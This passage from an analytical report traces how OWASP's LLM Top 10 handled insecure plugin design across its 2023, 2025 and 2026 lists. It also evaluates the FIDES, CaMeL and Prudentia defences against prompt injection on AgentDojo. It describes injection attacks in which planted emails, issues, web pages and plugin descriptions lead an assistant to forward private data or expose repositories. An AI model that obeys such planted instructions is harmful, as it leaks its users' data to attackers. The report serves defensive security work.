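- **Confidentiality** is the set of people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. An action with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, requires a trusted context. The policy can permit a tool to send data out from an untrusted context if every recipient is allowed to read the data. In the GitHub attack, the check would have blocked the pull request because the planted issue would have made the context untrusted and the public isn't allowed to read private repositories.

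On its own, this rule would be very restrictive, because reading a single email would bar the agent from most further actions. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context. It stores the text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to another tool by name. If the task requires information from the text, a second model with no access to tools can extract it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments, with prompt injections planted in the data. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The task columns give the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

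| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES allowed 21 attacks without the policy checks and none with them. Hiding the text recovered some of the lost usefulness. The researchers reached the count of zero by reviewing each case and excluding attacks that only altered some text, such as a summary, so an attacker could still mislead the user without controlling what the agent did.

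Many of the failures are hard to avoid. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is stricter than FIDES about untrusted data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL also hides this data in variables, but its plan can't depend on anything the tools return. FIDES can look at the data, but it then operates under tighter limits.

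Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that these comparisons are unfair to source tracking. Many real agents ask for approval before every serious action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call fails the policy. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Their own system, Prudentia, gives the model the policies so that it can plan around them. It completed 59% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 24% for the ordinary agent.

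Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once rather than answering ten prompts. That one decision matters much more, however, and a person can easily miss an instruction hidden in a long or specially formatted email. The researchers assume that users will always catch malicious requests, but the evidence on approval fatigue gives good reason to doubt this.

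Both systems also assume that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. They would help with an honest plugin like Zapier's, but they don't address a plugin like AMZPRO, whose description contained instructions to ChatGPT.

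## Where the entry went in the 2025 and 2026 lists

OWASP released its second list, the 2025 edition, on 19 November 2024. It no longer included Insecure Plugin Design or Model Theft. The number LLM07 went to System Prompt Leakage, the risk that someone will extract the hidden instructions a developer has given a model.

In its announcement, OWASP (2024) said it had added System Prompt Leakage because contributors had asked for it and there had been real exploits, and had expanded Excessive Agency because developers were giving models more autonomy. It gave no reason for dropping Insecure Plugin Design and didn't say where the contents had gone. Secure Code Warrior, which trains developers in security, told its customers only that OWASP had removed the entry. Tracing the contents therefore means comparing the texts of the two lists.

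### What survived

Most of the remaining content is in two entries. Improper Output Handling (LLM05:2025) covers applications that use a model's output without checking it. Excessive Agency (LLM06:2025) covers models that have more functions, permissions or autonomy than their task needs.

| Vulnerability in LLM07:2023 | Nearest text in 2025 | How close |
|---|---|---|
| The plugin takes all its parameters in one text field | Improper Output Handling: validate the model's responses before they reach backend functions | Partial, with nothing about separate fields |
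| The plugin accepts a configuration string that can override its settings | General advice on checking input | No clear successor |
| The plugin accepts raw SQL or program code | Improper Output Handling: don't pass model output straight to a shell or to eval, and use parameterized queries | Close |
| The plugin authenticates without explicit authorization to a particular plugin | Excessive Agency: act as the specific user, with the fewest privileges necessary | Partial, because it doesn't ask whether the user authorized this plugin |
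| The plugin assumes that the user wrote everything the model sends | Excessive Agency: get human approval for high-impact actions, and check every request in the system that receives it | Partial, because it doesn't name the false assumption |

Neither entry has an equivalent of OWASP's main recommendation in 2023, strict parameterized input with type and range checks. The advice in both entries to validate or sanitize input doesn't extend to designing a tool with separate, typed fields.

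OWASP's less prominent recommendation that plugins use API keys, which identify the calling program, also disappeared. The keys were meant to make authorization decisions "reflect the plugin route rather than the default interactive user". A service could then apply stricter rules to a request made through a plugin than to one the same person made directly. GitHub, for example, could let people use its website to make a repository public but refuse the same request from a plugin. That would have stopped Chat with Code from exposing private repositories, even though the login was genuine.

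### Excessive Agency and the mailbox example

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* assumes that a model will sometimes make a harmful request because of prompt injection, a badly written prompt or an ordinary mistake. The amount of damage depends on what the application lets the model do.

OWASP's example is an assistant that summarizes a user's incoming email. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions, and the model follows them by searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. All three causes of Excessive Agency contribute:

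- The assistant only has to read email, but the developer chose an extension that can also send it. This is excessive functionality, and an extension that only reads email would remove it.
- The extension's login allows sending, which is excessive permission. With a read-only OAuth scope, the email service would refuse to send anything, even if the extension tried.
- The extension sends messages without asking anyone. This is excessive autonomy, and the remedy is to have the user review each message and press "send".

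Any one of these fixes would prevent the forwarding. OWASP adds that limiting how many messages the extension can send would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

The two read-only fixes fail if the assistant can send data out by any route other than email. A read-only mailbox wouldn't have stopped Rehberger's Zapier attack, which sent the stolen summary out in a web address. An assistant that reads both email and web pages may need each of its tools for its task, so a developer who checks them one at a time could find nothing excessive.

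Little of this was new in 2025. OWASP's 2023 version, *LLM08*, already had the three causes, the six examples of them and seven of the eight preventive measures. It also had the mailbox scenario, but with the attacker using the account to send spam. For 2025, OWASP mostly replaced "plugin" with "extension", and added a description of agents that call a model repeatedly and can receive malicious instructions from other agents. It also narrowed its advice on human approval from all actions to high-impact ones, which is sensible because people quickly tire of approval prompts.

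The eighth measure is the best evidence that OWASP moved part of Insecure Plugin Design into Excessive Agency. It recommends following the Application Security Verification Standard, OWASP's checklist for ordinary software, with particular attention to sanitizing input, as well as analysing source code and testing running software. Insecure Plugin Design had recommended the same standard and the same kinds of test, while the 2023 version of Excessive Agency had recommended neither. The advice doesn't fit Excessive Agency well, because a tool that checks its input perfectly can still have functions that its application doesn't need.

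### Improper Output Handling

A plugin's input is the model's output, so unchecked plugin input fits under OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. The entry's examples include model output that goes directly into a system shell or a function such as eval, SQL that the application runs without parameterization, and file paths that it builds without sanitization. The faults in llm_math, SQLDatabaseChain and lanhu-mcp all belong here. The entry's references include Rehberger's account of the Zapier attack.

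The entry recommends parameterized queries, which have placeholders for values. This is narrower than the old advice to use parameterized input, which limits what the model can request at all. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chatbot to delete every table in a database, and the model writes the query. Placeholders don't help because the deletion is the query itself, not a value inside it. OWASP recommends scrutinizing the query. A database account that can't delete tables is a better defense, but that advice is in the Excessive Agency entry.

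OWASP also tells developers to treat the model "as any other user". This is good advice for handling input, because developers already know not to trust what users type. It is less helpful for authorization, because a plugin that treats the model as the logged-in user will accept a forged request, as Zapier's did.

### Supply Chain says nothing about plugins

Supply Chain overlapped with Insecure Plugin Design in 2023, since many applications use plugins that someone else wrote. The 2023 Supply Chain entry, OWASP's *LLM05*, advised developers to use only reputable plugins, test them for their application's needs and watch for unauthorized ones. For the flaws themselves, it referred readers to Insecure Plugin Design, which it recommended as a guide for evaluating other people's plugins.

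In 2025, OWASP removed all of this. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* doesn't contain the word "plugin" or "extension". It is mainly about models, training data, software packages and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour). Its 13 attack scenarios don't include the flight-search plugin that defrauds its users. A developer could still apply its general advice to a plugin, such as vetting suppliers, keeping an inventory of components and requiring signed code. But none of that advice covers what makes a plugin different, such as its ability to put instructions into the model's context.

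Plugins therefore didn't move into Supply Chain. The 2025 list's Excessive Agency entry mentions a malicious or compromised extension as one possible source of prompt injection, but includes no advice on choosing a trustworthy one.

### Whether plugins needed their own entry

The entry had overlapped with others from the beginning, which was a good reason to merge it. In its July 2023 draft, OWASP defined Insecure Output Handling as a fault of "plugins or apps" that accept a model's output without scrutiny. In its slides for version 1.1, OWASP (2023) warned of remote code execution under both that entry and Insecure Plugin Design. One example under Excessive Agency was a plugin meant to run one shell command that fails to block others. A developer with such a plugin could have classified the flaw under any of the three entries.

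The word "plugin" had also become dated. OpenAI had ended ChatGPT's plugins seven months before the 2025 list appeared, and OWASP noted in the new list that different vendors used the terms "tools", "skills" and "plugins". This is a weaker argument for dropping the entry, since OWASP could have renamed it, as it did when Model Denial of Service became Unbounded Consumption.

The case for a separate entry is that it gave plugin authors rules they could test. An author can send a plugin a number outside the permitted range and see whether the plugin rejects it. Some of this testing can be automated. Escape's *LLM Insecure Plugin Design* documents a check in the company's security scanner that is based on LLM07:2023 and rated "high" severity. By contrast, the repeated advice to developers in Excessive Agency is to allow only the minimum necessary. Whether a send function is necessary depends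 on the application, and someone who publishes a public email tool can't know which applications will adopt it.

That problem has grown with MCP, because one person often writes the server and another connects it to a model. Server developers still seem to need the old advice, since most of the MCP vulnerabilities Shi and colleagues collected involved unchecked input. The developers of the vulnerable servers could have found most of what they needed in OWASP's general standards, but only if they had known to look there.

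Merging the categories was reasonable, but OWASP should have kept the advice on typed fields. It could have added a sentence about them to Improper Output Handling, as it added one about testing to Excessive Agency.

### The 2026 list

OWASP released the third list in August 2026, again without a plugin entry. OWASP (2026) said the list draws on thousands of real security incidents. SC Media reported the full order, in which the entries closest to Insecure Plugin Design had moved considerably.

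| Entry | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 |
| System Prompt Leakage, renamed Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | 8 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 |

The number LLM07 now belongs to Misinformation, its third meaning in three lists.

The renamed entry, Hidden Context Exposure, is somewhat relevant to plugins. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it covers everything the model can see and the user can't, including tool schemas, which describe each tool's functions and fields. An attacker who extracts the schemas learns what the model could be made to do. OWASP advises developers to assume that people will discover the hidden context and to keep secrets out of it.

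### How incidents affected the ranking

For the 2026 list, OWASP checked its experts' vote against incident records. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to categorize. The vote made up three-quarters of each entry's score and the incidents one-quarter, because the project leaders didn't want a single unusual year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

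Wilson also said the risks were purely theoretical when OWASP wrote the first list. That is too strong for plugins, because NVIDIA had already reported the LangChain flaws and OWASP's own draft had cited real exploits.

The vote and the incident data sometimes produced very different rankings. Prompt injection came first, as it had in both earlier lists, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says developers work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the incident count alone can't confirm it. The way incidents are classified may also matter. The theft in the mailbox example involves both prompt injection and excessive agency, but a database might record only the stolen email.

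Excessive Agency had support from both experts and the incident record. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, called it the risk on which the two agree most clearly. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, was sceptical of its high rank. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency could leave the system less secure. His objection has some force against limits on autonomy, but an email summarizer doesn't need a send function, and having one wouldn't help it repair itself.

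Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that Improper Output Handling fell in the list because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe. OWASP widened the entry to include programs that automatically load links in a model's output and so can leak data to an attacker's server.

A risk's rank mostly reflects how important practitioners consider it relative to the nine others, across all kinds of applications. It doesn't measure how often a fault occurs in a particular kind of software or how much harm it would do there, so unchecked input can rank tenth and still be the most common vulnerability in MCP servers.

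### Tool misuse in the list for agents

OWASP announced a separate list for AI agents on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). According to Invicti, the list for language models covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. The 2026 version of Excessive Agency refers readers to the agentic list for such cases.

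TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, and Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited. The Zapier attack fits both, since a poisoned web page led ChatGPT to misuse a legitimate plugin with the user's own access. Together, the two entries are closer to the authorization half of Insecure Plugin Design than anything in the 2025 list.

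The agentic list also restores coverage of malicious plugins, which OWASP had cut from Supply Chain. Its entry on Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) includes compromised tools, so it covers a malicious flight-search plugin.
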